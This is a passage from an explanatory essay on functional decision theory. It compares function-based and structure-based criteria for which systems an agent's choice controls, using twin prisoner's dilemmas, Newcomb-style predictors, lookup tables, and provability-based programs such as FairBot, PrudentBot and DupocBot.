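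*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) sums up functional decision theory in the slogan "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action". In the paper's main example, Death tells an agent in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. He has already predicted whether she will stay or flee to Aleppo. He might have made the prediction by running a copy of her decision procedure, or by looking her up in an appointment book that lists where she will be each day.

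The appointment book is a kind of lookup table, but Levinstein and Soares hold that its contents depend on the agent's algorithm as long as she thinks it predicts her reliably. They contrast it with a predictor in Newcomb's problem who looks only at eye colour. Even if 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes, a blue-eyed agent's choice makes no difference to that prediction. An accurate prediction depends on the agent's choice only if it is accurate because of what her algorithm outputs. The predictor does not have to work the way she does.

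| Version | What the agent chooses | What changes with it |
|---|---|---|
| Dai | The output of program S on input X | Programs that run S, and programs whose outputs are logically related to it |
| Yudkowsky | The output of an abstract computation | Systems whose outputs that output implies |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | The output of a decision function, or a whole policy | Systems that compute the function or represent it accurately |
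| Levinstein and Soares | The output of an algorithm | Systems that run the same or a similar algorithm, and predictions that depend on it |

The words in the middle column suggest anything from a particular program to just a function. The right-hand column is more consistent, since none of the versions requires every affected system to share the agent's internal steps. Researchers have not settled on one version. For example, *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies several forms of updateless decision theory.

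### What stays the same when the output changes?

Functional decision theory relies on an agent supposing that her function gives a different output. This is a problem if "function" is taken strictly, because a function with a different output would be a different function. For example, the majority function cooperates on yes, yes, no. A function that defects on that combination is not the majority function, even if it agrees with it on the other seven. When an agent supposes that her function defects here, something must stay the same, or it is unclear why the result should still be her function, or her twin's.

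The problem is worse for a computation with no inputs left to vary. If computations are described only by their outputs, 6288 + 1048 is the same computation as 7000 + 336, because both give 7336. By that standard, any two decisions to take one box would also be the same, whatever reasoning led to them. To tell them apart, the agent must either consider a range of inputs or identify a computation partly by how it gets its answer.

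She could hold the program fixed and suppose that it gives a different output, but the effects of this supposition depend on the program. Suppose the counter defects on yes, yes, no. The natural way to imagine this is that a total of two no longer leads to cooperation, so the counter also defects on the other two combinations with exactly two yeses. If the table defects on the same input, it is natural to imagine that only that row is different. The same supposition therefore changes three of the counter's answers but only one of the table's, even though they compute the same function.

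Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, raises a general version of this problem. Suppose the theory recommends one action in one decision problem and another in a second. If an agent imagines the theory giving a different recommendation in the first problem, can she assume that its recommendation in the second stays the same? If not, Schwarz points out, she may choose an action in the first problem because of the benefits of acting differently in the second.

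Yudkowsky and Soares accept that functional decision theory requires an agent to suppose something impossible. If a decision function outputs "cooperate" on some input, it does so by logical necessity, just as 6288 + 1048 must be 7336. The theory therefore needs an account of logical counterfactuals, suppositions that a fixed computation gives an output it does not in fact give. Yudkowsky and Soares don't have such an account, and they call this the theory's main drawback compared with causal decision theory.

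They consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians can reason about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is impossible. An agent also only needs to answer narrow questions, such as how a certain prediction would change if her algorithm's output were different. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein tried to make such reasoning exact, once with graphs and once with a search for proofs.

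Yudkowsky and Soares also considered a variant, FDT′, meant to avoid impossible suppositions. The agent asks what would happen if she used a different decision function, rather than what would happen if her own function had a different output. She works out how well she would do with each function in a set of alternatives, then acts as the best one would. Her actual function, *d*, makes this comparison and is not in the set. These suppositions don't seem impossible, since someone could have built her to use one of the alternatives.

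They rejected FDT′ because the predictor in Newcomb's problem predicts the output of *d*, so if the agent imagines only herself using a different function, the prediction stays the same and she takes both boxes. For the prediction to change with her choice, she must also imagine that everyone who predicts *d* predicts as if *d* behaved like the alternative function. But *d* does not behave like that, so she is again supposing something impossible.

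The twin prisoner's dilemma has the same difficulty. If the agent replaces only her own function, her twin still uses *d*, and she has no reason to cooperate. If she replaces the twin's function too, she has to decide which other systems get the replacement. A lookup table that computes the same function as *d* would get it under the function criterion but not under the structure criterion. FDT′ offers no way to choose between the two criteria.

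Schwarz suggests that the agent could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses a given action in the present problem. Such agents could exist, so he doesn't see why Yudkowsky and Soares preferred to suppose a mathematical falsehood. His suggestion works well for a predictor who has studied the agent, since a different kind of agent would have led to a different prediction. It works less well for a twin that arose independently, such as a stranger's program on the far side of the universe, which would presumably have stayed the same if the agent had been different. To include that program in what her choice controls, as the example of the alien calculator seems to require, she has to suppose something about the function that both systems compute.

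Including so much also causes problems, as another of Schwarz's examples shows. A man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that having them would make him miserable, but he values existing even if he is miserable. He also has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended having no children, he might never have been born, so it recommends having them. Schwarz objects that the man is considering what the theory recommends to everyone, not just the consequences of his own dispositions.

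Schwarz also doubts that anyone can make the impossible supposition precise. In standard logic, everything follows from a contradiction. If the theory recommends one box, supposing that it recommends two implies that the opaque box is empty, that it contains $1,000,000, and that it contains a round square. An agent who reasoned this way could not compare her options, so she needs some rule for which consequences to draw.

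Yudkowsky discussed one part of such a rule in *What program are you*. Suppose an agent learns that her twin, a system built like her, has chosen to defect. She can infer that it calculated defecting to be better. But when she only supposes that her own computation outputs "defect", she should conclude that her twin defects too, but not that defecting is better, because that would assume the answer she is trying to work out. The formula in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* achieves this by cutting the link between the computation's output and the starting conditions that produce it.

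That cut favours the function criterion for control. Within the supposition, the agent's output no longer follows from the steps that normally lead to it, so a change in those steps can't change the twin's action. Only the connection between the two outputs can. Shared causal structure could still be the agent's reason for believing that the outputs are connected.

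## How do decisions change under each criterion?

Suppose a computer program uses functional decision theory to play the twin prisoner's dilemma for money. Its criterion for what counts as itself determines which other systems' actions it assumes would change with its own.

The payoffs are again those of Yudkowsky and Soares. Each player gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Both players receive the same input, a description of the game that includes what kind of system is in each room. The agent's policy also covers other descriptions. For example, it defects in a game where cooperating costs it money and helps nobody.

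### Six counterparts

The agent plays one game against each of these:

- an exact copy;
- a compiled version;
- a stranger's program, which always gives the same output as the agent but uses a different method;
- a recorded table, which someone filled by running the agent on every possible description and writing down what it did;
- a coin-toss table, which someone filled by tossing a coin for each row, and which happens to match the agent in every row;
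- a machine that cooperates whatever description it receives.

The table below gives the action each criterion recommends and what the agent wins by taking it. The first results column uses a weaker version of the function criterion, which compares outputs only for the game being played.

| Counterpart | Same output on this input | Same output on all inputs | Same causal structure |
|---|---|---|---|
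| Exact copy | Cooperate, $1,000,000 | Cooperate, $1,000,000 | Cooperate, $1,000,000 |
| Compiled version | Cooperate, $1,000,000 | Cooperate, $1,000,000 | Cooperate, $1,000,000, if the compiler kept the structure; otherwise defect, $1,000 |
| Stranger's program | Cooperate, $1,000,000 | Cooperate, $1,000,000 | Defect, $1,000 |
| Recorded table | Cooperate, $1,000,000 | Cooperate, $1,000,000 | Defect, $1,000 |
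| Coin-toss table | Cooperate, $1,000,000 | Cooperate, $1,000,000 | Defect, $1,000 |
| Machine that always cooperates | No clear answer: $1,000,000 or $1,001,000 | Defect, $1,001,000 | Defect, $1,001,000 |

Each of the first five counterparts makes the same choice as the agent, either to cooperate or to defect. An agent that uses the structure criterion defects against the recorded table because it assumes that the table's entry would be the same whatever it chose, in which case defecting would earn it an extra $1,000. But the entry records what this agent does in exactly this game, so it is also "defect", and the agent gets only $1,000.

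Under the structure criterion, a technical detail can greatly change how much an agent wins. The agent might win $1,000,000 against its own program compiled with inlined subroutines, but only $1,000 against the same program reduced to a logical formula.

Comparing outputs on a single input fails with the machine that always cooperates. If the agent cooperates, the outputs match, so it counts the machine as itself and concludes that defecting would make the machine defect too. If the agent defects, the outputs differ, so it doesn't count the machine as itself and concludes that defecting is better. The criterion therefore supports whichever choice the agent makes, even though cooperating costs it $1,000. Comparing outputs on all inputs avoids this problem, because the machine also cooperates in games where the agent would defect, so the agent doesn't count it as itself.

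### How probable does the dependence have to be?

The agent may not know what is in the other room. Let *q* be the probability that the counterpart's output follows the agent's choice, meaning that it would have been different if the agent had chosen differently. Otherwise the output is fixed independently, and the counterpart cooperates with some probability *c*. The agent's average winnings are then

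- *q* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *q*) × *c* × $1,000,000 for cooperating;
- *q* × $1,000 + (1 − *q*) × (*c* × $1,000,000 + $1,000) for defecting.

The expected payoff of cooperating minus that of defecting is $1,000,000*q* − $1,000, so cooperating is better whenever *q* exceeds 1/1000. The value of *c* doesn't matter, because defecting against an independent counterpart gains $1,000 whether it cooperates or defects.

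The threshold is much higher with the payoffs that game theorists often use, in which a lone defector gets 5, mutual cooperation pays 3 each, mutual defection pays 1 each and a lone cooperator gets 0. Cooperating then beats defecting by

2*q* − (1 − *q*)(1 + *c*)

If an independent counterpart cooperates half the time, *q* must exceed 3/7, or about 43%. The threshold is 1/3 if an independent counterpart never cooperates and rises to 1/2 if it always does, because defecting gains 1 point against a defector and 2 against a cooperator.

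In Neal's example, Alice and Sue are embezzlers who face the same payoffs and can't communicate. Suppose cooperating would raise Alice's probability that Sue cooperates, and defecting would lower it by the same amount. Neal shows that an evidential decision theorist in Alice's position should cooperate if these two probabilities differ by more than 1/1000. This requires little similarity between Alice and Sue. Neal calculates that Alice's own choice would be strong enough evidence unless she already had evidence equivalent to knowing the choices of about 1,000 similar people, half of whom cooperated.

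Neal nevertheless thinks Alice should defect. If embezzlers from one population pair up at random, cooperators and defectors meet the same mix of partners, and the cooperators end up $1,000 poorer on average. Alice's choice is evidence about Sue's because the same education or habits of thought may have influenced both, but Sue wouldn't necessarily have acted differently if Alice had. In the agent's calculation, *q* has to measure the probability that Sue would have, and the two criteria are competing accounts of when she would.

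Under either criterion, the agent should cooperate if there is more than a 1 in 1,000 chance that its counterpart qualifies. Suppose the description says there is a 1% chance of an exact copy and a 99% chance of a recorded table. By the structure criterion, *q* is 0.01 and cooperating is worth $9,000 more on average than defecting, so the agent cooperates. The table's entry for this description is also "cooperate", so the agent wins $1,000,000 whichever counterpart it faces. Oddly, if the description had said that the counterpart was certainly the table, the agent would have defected and won $1,000.

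Finding out which counterpart it faces would therefore leave the agent with $10,990 on average, so it would pay up to $989,010 not to know. Yudkowsky and Soares raise a similar complaint against evidential decision theory, because they hold that a rational agent should never expect to be worse off for learning something. If both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent, an evidential decision theorist would pay for a blindfold. Without one, she would take both boxes if she saw a full box, and the predictor, foreseeing this, would leave that box empty.

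### Predictors that take shortcuts

The structure criterion can also lead to a worse result in Newcomb's problem. A predictor can simulate the agent step by step, or it can study the agent's program and prove what the program will output, just as someone can tell that 987 × 654 is even without multiplying. Suppose one predictor uses such a proof, another runs a complete simulation, and both are always right. An agent that uses the structure criterion takes one box when it faces the simulator and gets $1,000,000. The proof does not share the agent's causal structure, so the agent takes both boxes when it faces the other predictor and gets $1,000. Under the function criterion, the agent takes one box each time.

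Other people could exploit this difference. In Yudkowsky and Soares's mechanical blackmail problem, a blackmailer has a program that will publish information damaging to both her and the agent. Publication would cost the agent $1,000,000, and once the program is running, only a payment of $1,000 can stop it. The blackmailer is a perfect predictor and starts the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay. A functional decision theorist refuses to pay because she supposes that if she refused, the blackmailer would have predicted the refusal and not started the program.

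An agent that uses the structure criterion refuses to pay only if the blackmailer predicted its choice by simulating it. If she used a shortcut instead, the agent regards her prediction as fixed and pays to avoid the larger loss, so a blackmailer who knows this will use a shortcut.

People also predict one another without running detailed simulations. In Derek Parfit's hitchhiker problem, a driver finds someone dying in the desert and offers her a lift if she promises to pay $1,000 in the city. The driver can't enforce the promise, but in Yudkowsky and Soares's version she can detect lies with 99% accuracy. If dying is as bad as losing $1,000,000, a hitchhiker who would pay loses $10,990 on average:

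0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990

A hitchhiker who uses the structure criterion has no reason to pay once she is in the city, because the driver can judge whether she is lying without reproducing her deliberation. The driver detects in advance that she won't pay 99% of the time and leaves her behind, so she loses $990,000 on average.

Neal argues that only a simulation could predict people almost infallibly, because a choice may depend on whether a certain memory happens to surface, or even on whether a pencil lead breaks. If he is right, nearly perfect predictors of people would probably satisfy the structure criterion, which limits how often the problem would arise. The argument is weaker for computer programs, many of which a predictor could analyse without running them, and it doesn't cover a driver who predicts correctly 99% of the time.

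The two criteria agree when the predictor relies on cruder statistics. Neal describes a town of Norwegians and Italians, two groups that tend to choose differently in Newcomb's problem. A predictor might reach 80% accuracy from church membership, library loans or bowling scores. None of these records computes a resident's decision function or shares her causal structure, and they would have been the same if she had reached another conclusion. She should therefore take both boxes under either criterion, as Neal also recommends.

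### Matches by chance

The coin-toss table is a problem for the function criterion. *Cheating Death in Damascus* states that all implementations of one function have the same results. Taken literally, this rule covers a table that matches the agent by luck. An agent that applies the rule supposes that the table's entry would be different if the agent chose differently, although nothing about the agent affected how the coins landed.

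In the comparison of six counterparts, cooperating with the coin-toss table appeared worth $999,000 more than defecting, but only because the comparison left out all the tables that don't match the agent. Half of all coin-toss tables contain "cooperate" for this game, whatever the agent's policy. Against the full set of tables, an agent wins an average of $500,000 by cooperating and $501,000 by defecting.

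Before it chooses, the agent also needs some way to know that the table matches. Suppose an announcer tosses a coin to fill in the entry for this game, then perfectly predicts what the agent would do on hearing the word "match". The announcer says "match" if the predicted action is the same as the entry, and otherwise stays silent. The agent defects if it hears nothing.

| Agent's policy | Entry is "cooperate" | Entry is "defect" | Average |
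|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate on hearing "match" | Hears "match", wins $1,000,000 | Hears nothing, wins $1,000 | $500,500 |
| Defect on hearing "match" | Hears nothing, wins $1,001,000 | Hears "match", wins $1,000 | $501,000 |

An agent that counts every matching table as itself cooperates when it hears "match", and this policy costs it $500 on average. Its choice affects when it hears the word but does not affect the entry.

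Yudkowsky and Soares use a problem with the same pattern, the XOR blackmail, to criticise evidential decision theory. An agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A perfect predictor who knows whether the rumour is true writes to ask for $1,000, but sends the letter only if there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she won't. Once she has the letter, paying would prove that the house is free of termites, so an evidential decision theorist pays. A functional decision theorist refuses, because her decision affects whether she gets the letter but not whether she has termites. She would make the evidential decision theorist's mistake with the table if she treated a chance match as herself.

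### Where did the entries come from?

The recorded table and the coin-toss table differ only in their history. They contain the same entries and read them out in the same way, so they compute the same function and have the same causal structure, and neither criterion distinguishes them.

Yudkowsky's *GAZP vs. GLUT* (2008) examines the history of such tables in a debate about consciousness. A "GLUT" is a giant lookup table, in this case one that stores a human brain's response to every possible input. The "GAZP" is his generalised anti-zombie principle, where a zombie is a being that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences. If the table controlled a body, that body would write philosophy papers about consciousness. A table like this is extremely improbable, so Yudkowsky asks what made it match a human brain. He considers three possibilities:

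- Someone calculated the entries from a description of a brain. The table then resembles a mobile phone, which can talk about consciousness only because it transmits the words of someone at the other end.
- Someone made a vast number of random tables and picked out one that behaved like a human. The table is still like a phone, but with one more link in the chain, because whatever made the selection had to recognise human behaviour.
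- Someone picked the table at random and it matched by pure chance. Yudkowsky thinks that this table wouldn't be conscious. He adds that when a philosopher simply stipulates such a coincidence, the match comes from the philosopher.

Yudkowsky's question also applies to control, whether or not he is right about consciousness and whether or not the agent might itself be the table. If the entries came from running the agent, they would have been different if the agent's computation had given different outputs. The same is true if someone searched through random tables for one that matched the agent, because a different policy would have led them to select a different table. If the match is pure chance, the table would have been the same whatever the agent computed. If the match is only stipulated in a thought experiment, the agent can't learn from it what its choice affects.

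An agent often won't know how a table was filled, but it can infer a good deal from the entries. Suppose it starts with a one in a million credence that the table is a recording, made by running the agent, and otherwise thinks the entries came from coin tosses. Each matching row it checks doubles the odds that the table is a recording. After ten matching rows the probability is just over 1/1000, which is enough for the agent to cooperate at Yudkowsky and Soares's payoffs. After 40, the odds are about a million to one in favour of a recording. Large tables that match by chance are therefore more of a problem for defining the function criterion than for an agent that uses it.

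Each criterion could be changed to take history into account. Under the structure criterion, the agent could count the earlier run that filled the recorded table as itself and treat the table's entries as ordinary effects of that run. It would then cooperate with the recorded table but still defect against the coin-toss table. It would also take one box if the predictor had simulated it and kept only a note of the result.

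Under the function criterion, the agent could require that something explains why the other system's behaviour matches its own, and that this would have produced a match even if the agent's policy had been different. A common cause could be the explanation. Meulemans and colleagues argue that when an agent is uncertain about the causes that shaped both its policy and its environment, its beliefs about the two are linked. Their account covers agents that share parts of their policies as well as identical copies. But a common cause can't be the only acceptable explanation, since the alien-built calculator would agree with ours without one.

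With these changes, the criteria agree about both tables. They still disagree about a stranger's program that reliably gives the same answers, and about predictors that use proofs. The revised structure criterion also has a strange consequence for compilers. If a compiler runs the agent on every input and saves the answers, the resulting table counts as an effect of the agent. If the compiler only rewrites the agent's instructions as an equivalent formula, the formula doesn't count, because the compiler never runs the agent. The agent would cooperate with the table and defect against the formula, even though the formula still computes its answers rather than looking them up.

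### Can payoffs settle the question?

Over the six games, an agent using the function criterion wins $6,001,000. An agent using the structure criterion wins $3,004,000 if the compiled version qualifies, and a causal decision theorist, who always defects, wins $1,006,000. These totals seem to favour the function criterion if the purpose of a decision theory is to get good results, but $999,000 of its lead comes from the coin-toss table, where the advantage depends on ignoring the tables that don't match.

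Someone can also rig a game to reward or punish any theory. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a rule that always picks the alphabetically first action. It does very well if a predictor rewards exactly the agents who follow it, but that is no reason to adopt it. In an online exchange, *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, one contributor imagines a government that tortures everyone who believes functional decision theory. Another replies that anyone could invent such a law against any theory, and that the claim for functional decision theory covers only fair problems.

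Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that problem. Newcomb's problem is fair by this standard because the predictor rewards anyone who predictably takes one box, whatever their reasons. They had not found an intuitively fair problem in which functional decision theory does worse than a rival theory, though they acknowledged having no exact definition of fairness.

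The game against the recorded table also seems fair, since the payoffs depend only on which actions the two players take. When each agent plays against a recording of itself, an agent that uses the function criterion wins $1,000,000 and one that uses the structure criterion wins $1,000. Suppose both instead face the table recorded from the agent that uses the function criterion, which contains "cooperate". The agent that uses the structure criterion then defects and wins $1,001,000, which is $1,000 more than the other agent. Which agent does better therefore depends on whether a fair contest gives every agent the same table or gives each agent a recording of itself.

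Yudkowsky and Soares found a similar difficulty. Someone might have a copy of a functional decision theorist and punish anyone who acts as the copy does. The functional decision theorist always loses this game, though followers of other theories might win. Yudkowsky and Soares think the right comparison for a causal decision theorist is a game that uses a copy of him instead, but they don't know how to translate problems between theories in general.

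In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) makes the comparison exact by imagining a policy-maker who can get a whole population to follow one decision theory, for example through education. The best theory is the one that would give the population the highest average payoff. If people's models of the world are correct and their decision theory affects their payoffs only through their actions, causal decision theory does at least as well as evidential decision theory.

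Newcomb's problem can violate the second condition. The predictor might detect effects of the theory itself, such as eye movements or neural activity, and the theory would then affect the contents of the box as well as the action. Causal decision theory does better than evidential decision theory only if switching the population to it raises the chance of a "two boxes" prediction by less than the smaller prize divided by the larger one. With the usual prizes, that ratio is 1/1000, the same threshold as for *q*.

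Sjölander's measure can also rank the two criteria, but the result depends on what the policy-maker's intervention affects. If he changes the agent's criterion before anyone records the table, the entries change too, and the agent gets $999,000 more under the function criterion. If he changes it afterwards, the table stays the same. He never affects a stranger's program outside the population, so teaching the agent to cooperate with that program costs it $1,000. Under functional decision theory, however, the agent's choice can control what the stranger's program does. Sjölander's measure treats the program as unaffected, so it isn't a neutral test of that claim.

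An agent can also compare options by looking for an action that is better whatever the rest of the world is like. An agent that uses the structure criterion can argue that defecting wins $1,000 more whatever the recorded table contains. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this argument assumes the table's entry stays the same when the agent imagines choosing differently. If the entry changes too, cooperating is better by $999,000. The standard for calling one action better in every case therefore depends on how the agent imagines alternatives.

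It is also doubtful that the two criteria apply to the same problem, because changing what counts as the agent changes the decision being made. If the agent and its counterpart are one agent, the game has a single player choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,000, whereas if they are two agents, each has to respond to the other's action. The criterion under which agents win more may therefore only describe an easier problem. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher quoted in *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment*, attributes much of academic philosophers' lack of interest in theories of this kind to a semantic disagreement about what decision theory is for.

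A theory that identifies agents by their genes makes the objection clearer. On this theory, identical twins are one agent, so a twin who follows it cooperates with her sister. If both twins follow it, they win $1,000,000 each, while two causal decision theorists win $1,000 each. Few people would conclude from this that a person is her genes. The theory gets the twins to cooperate by stipulating that they are one agent, without explaining why anyone should think of agents that way.

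Payoffs can count against a criterion that includes systems whose choices don't match the agent's. The gene theory has this flaw. Identical twins often choose differently, and someone who cooperates because her twin has the same genes gets nothing when the twin defects. The function criterion can't fail in this way, because systems that compute the same function give the same output on the same input. The structure criterion can't either, as long as both systems are working properly.

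An agent's winnings are less useful for deciding whether a criterion leaves out too much. A causal decision theorist who plays against her exact copy expects it to defect when she does and correctly predicts that she will win $1,000. She knows that pairs who cooperate win far more, but denies that her choice can make her copy cooperate. Her winnings are what she expected, so they give her no reason to change her mind.

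## How can an agent establish that a differently written program will choose as it does?

In the game against the stranger's program, the agent already knew that the two programs always gave the same output. In practice, an agent that uses the function criterion has to find out whether they do, usually by examining the other program's code. No method can do this for every program, so researchers have looked for narrower things an agent can check, such as whether the two programs' code is identical or whether it can prove that the other program will cooperate.

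### Why there is no general test

Henry Rice proved in 1951 that no program can correctly answer, for every program it receives, a question about which function that program computes, unless the answer is the same for every program. Rice's theorem covers questions such as "does this program always cooperate?" and "does this program compute the same function as the agent?", but not questions about a program's text, such as whether it contains a certain instruction.

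The proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose someone had a perfect equivalence checker and wanted to know whether a program P stops on a certain input. She could write a new program, T, that responds to any observation in two steps:

1. Run P on that input and ignore the result.
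2. Do whatever the agent would do given the observation.

T reaches the second step and computes the agent's function if P stops, but never gets there if P runs forever. We could therefore use the checker's result for T to determine whether P stops, so a perfect checker can't exist.

The problem remains even if we consider only programs that always stop. Suppose the possible observations are numbered, and T responds to observation *n* by running P for *n* steps. If P has stopped by then, T does the opposite of what the agent would do, and otherwise it does the same. T always chooses an action, but it matches the agent on every observation only if P never stops.

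Rice's theorem doesn't prevent an agent from proving that two particular programs are equivalent. For example, an agent can easily prove that a program that adds a number to itself gives the same result as one that multiplies the number by two.

The problem is also different for circuits with a fixed number of yes/no inputs, because an agent could in principle try every combination. *Complexity Classifications for Different Equivalence and Audit Problems for Boolean Circuits* (Böhler, Creignou and colleagues, 2012) describes circuit equivalence as a standard coNP-complete problem. A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has a short proof that is easy to check, which here is one combination of inputs on which the circuits disagree. "Complete" means that a fast method for this problem (one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size) would give a fast method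 for every problem in coNP. Such a method exists only if P = NP, which nobody has proved or disproved.

These results are about the hardest cases, and many pairs of circuits are much easier to compare. Suppose two circuits have 256 inputs and every gate is an exclusive-or, which switches on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. The circuits are equivalent if they agree on the 256 combinations in which a single input is on. Chip designers routinely check that a circuit still computes the same function after software has optimised it, as Graz University of Technology's *Lecture Notes for Logic and Computability* (2023) describe. The designers can connect the two circuits to an extra gate that switches on when the outputs differ, then use a solver to look for an input that turns the gate on. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the circuits are equivalent, however different their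 structures are.

### Cooperating only with identical code

Comparing two texts is much easier than comparing two functions. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) defines an open-source game as one in which players submit programs that read each other's source code and choose the players' actions. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) proposed a simple program for playing the prisoner's dilemma this way. It cooperates if the other player's program has the same text as its own, and otherwise it defects.

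If both players submit this program, both cooperate. Neither player can do better by switching to a different program, because the opponent's program defects against any text but its own. With Yudkowsky and Soares's payoffs, switching would reduce a player's winnings from $1,000,000 to at most $1,000. Tennenholtz uses the term "program equilibrium" for a pair of programs where neither player can gain by changing their own.

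This program, now usually called CliqueBot, is very fragile. If one author renames a variable, the two programs defect against each other and win $1,000 each. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, notes that the same happens if someone changes a comment, which doesn't affect what a program does. CliqueBot's test is much stricter than the structure criterion, since renaming a variable leaves the causal structure unchanged. CliqueBot's author could add a list of other acceptable texts, but would then have to work out in advance which programs belong on it.

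A more flexible program might simulate its opponent to see what it does. But if the opponent does the same, each simulation starts another, and neither program ever reaches a decision.

### How two different FairBots cooperate

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) replaced the comparison of texts with a search for a proof. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it, and defects otherwise. It looks for proofs in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, which can express claims about programs and proofs because both can be written as numbers. As long as Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it, so no opponent can exploit it.

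It is less obvious what happens when two FairBots meet. Both might find a proof and cooperate, or both might fail to find one and defect. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, settles the matter:

*If Peano arithmetic proves "if S is provable, then S is true", then it proves S.*

By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves "if S is provable, then S is true" only for statements S that it can also prove.

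Suppose two programmers have written FairBot in different ways. Let A be the statement "the first FairBot cooperates with the second", and B the statement "the second FairBot cooperates with the first". Peano arithmetic can prove each of these steps:

1. If A is provable, B is true, because the second FairBot cooperates when it finds a proof of A. Similarly, if B is provable, A is true.
2. If A and B are both provable, they are therefore both true.
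3. A proof of "A and B" provides a proof of each.
4. So if "A and B" is provable, "A and B" is true.

By Löb's theorem, "A and B" is provable. Each FairBot's search finds the proof it needs, and both cooperate.

Only the first step uses facts about the programs, and those facts concern what makes each program cooperate. The two FairBots can therefore be written in different programming languages and search for proofs in different ways. Barasz and colleagues showed that they can even use different axioms, within limits. Each FairBot only has to prove what the other does in this game, not that the other computes the same function.

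FairBot is what Barasz and colleagues call a modal agent. A modal agent's choice depends only on what can be proved about how its opponent acts towards it and towards certain simpler programs. Barasz and colleagues proved that a modal agent treats two opponents alike if Peano arithmetic proves that those opponents always act alike. The theorem does not cover opponents that always act alike if Peano arithmetic cannot prove that they do.

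### What PrudentBot adds

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and so wins $1,000 less than it would by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a serious fault, and illustrate it with a person who has a cold. The virus has in effect "cooperated" by not mutating into something worse, but few people would feel obliged to repay it by infecting their friends.

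Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if both of these conditions hold:

- Peano arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- A slightly stronger system, PA+1, proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

CooperateBot fails the second condition, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot and PrudentBot itself meet both conditions, and PrudentBot cooperates with them.

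PA+1 is Peano arithmetic with the extra axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. PrudentBot needs this axiom to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects only if it fails to find a proof that DefectBot cooperates, and if Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, such a proof would exist, because an inconsistent system proves everything. PrudentBot has to assume consistency because Kurt Gödel showed that Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own.

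Comparing outputs on a single input fails against a machine that always cooperates, as in the earlier game against that machine. PrudentBot avoids this by checking one more input. Barasz and colleagues proved that some such check is necessary. A modal agent that considers only how its opponent treats it and provably cooperates with FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, because both opponents provably cooperate with it.

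PrudentBot cooperates with some systems that the function criterion would not count as itself. For example, it cooperates with FairBot, even though the two act differently towards CooperateBot and so compute different functions.

PrudentBot can also fail to recognise a suitable partner. A commenter on *Is there only one FairBot?* describes a program that cooperates if Peano arithmetic proves that Peano arithmetic proves that its opponent cooperates. Nobody can exploit this program, and it cooperates with its own copies. It also defects against DefectBot, but PrudentBot's second check uses PA+1, which can't prove this without proving its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore defects against the program. A version that used the next stronger system, PA+2, for that check would cooperate.

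### Proofs of limited length

A real program can't search through proofs forever. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for searches with a length limit. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved it for a specific system of axioms in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, using Lean, in which a computer checks every step. Let S(*k*) be a statement that mentions a number *k*. Suppose the system proves, for all large *k*, that if S(*k*) has a proof of at most *k* symbols, then S(*k*) is true. Then S(*k*) has such a proof for all large enough *k*.

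The limited version of FairBot, DupocBot (short for "defect unless proof of cooperation"), considers only proofs of up to *k* symbols. Two copies cooperate when *k* is large enough, because the bounded theorem shows that a short enough proof then exists. This may be surprising, since a proof about one copy would seem to have to contain a proof about the other, and so on without end. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* also uses Lean to check the outcomes of games between programs of this kind, nine in all.

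The outcome depends heavily on the default action. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. By the same argument that makes two DupocBots cooperate, two CupodBots defect. Duclaux and colleagues solved the open problem of what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns each program into the other, and turns any proof about them into another proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore take opposite actions. DupocBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

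DupocBot and CupodBot have the same causal structure apart from the labels on their actions. If either program compared structures without looking at those labels, it would count the other as itself, even though the two always act differently when they meet.

Limits on proof length can also prevent an agent from proving true statements about another program. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that searches for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot, defects if it finds one and otherwise cooperates. It cooperates with DupocBot because the search fails. But DupocBot can confirm this only by proving that the search failed, and that proof may be longer than the search limit. Duclaux and colleagues showed that a system can't always prove within a given limit that a search with the same limit has failed. Whether it can in this case depends on an open question about how long certain proofs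 of consistency have to be. If the proof is too long, DupocBot defects even though the other program cooperates.

Duclaux and colleagues also worked out the equilibria when each player chooses from eight programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot and several that simulate their opponents. In some of these equilibria, both players are certain to cooperate. DupocBot is the only program that appears in all of those, and each player picks it with probability at least 1/9.

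### Simulating and testing the other program

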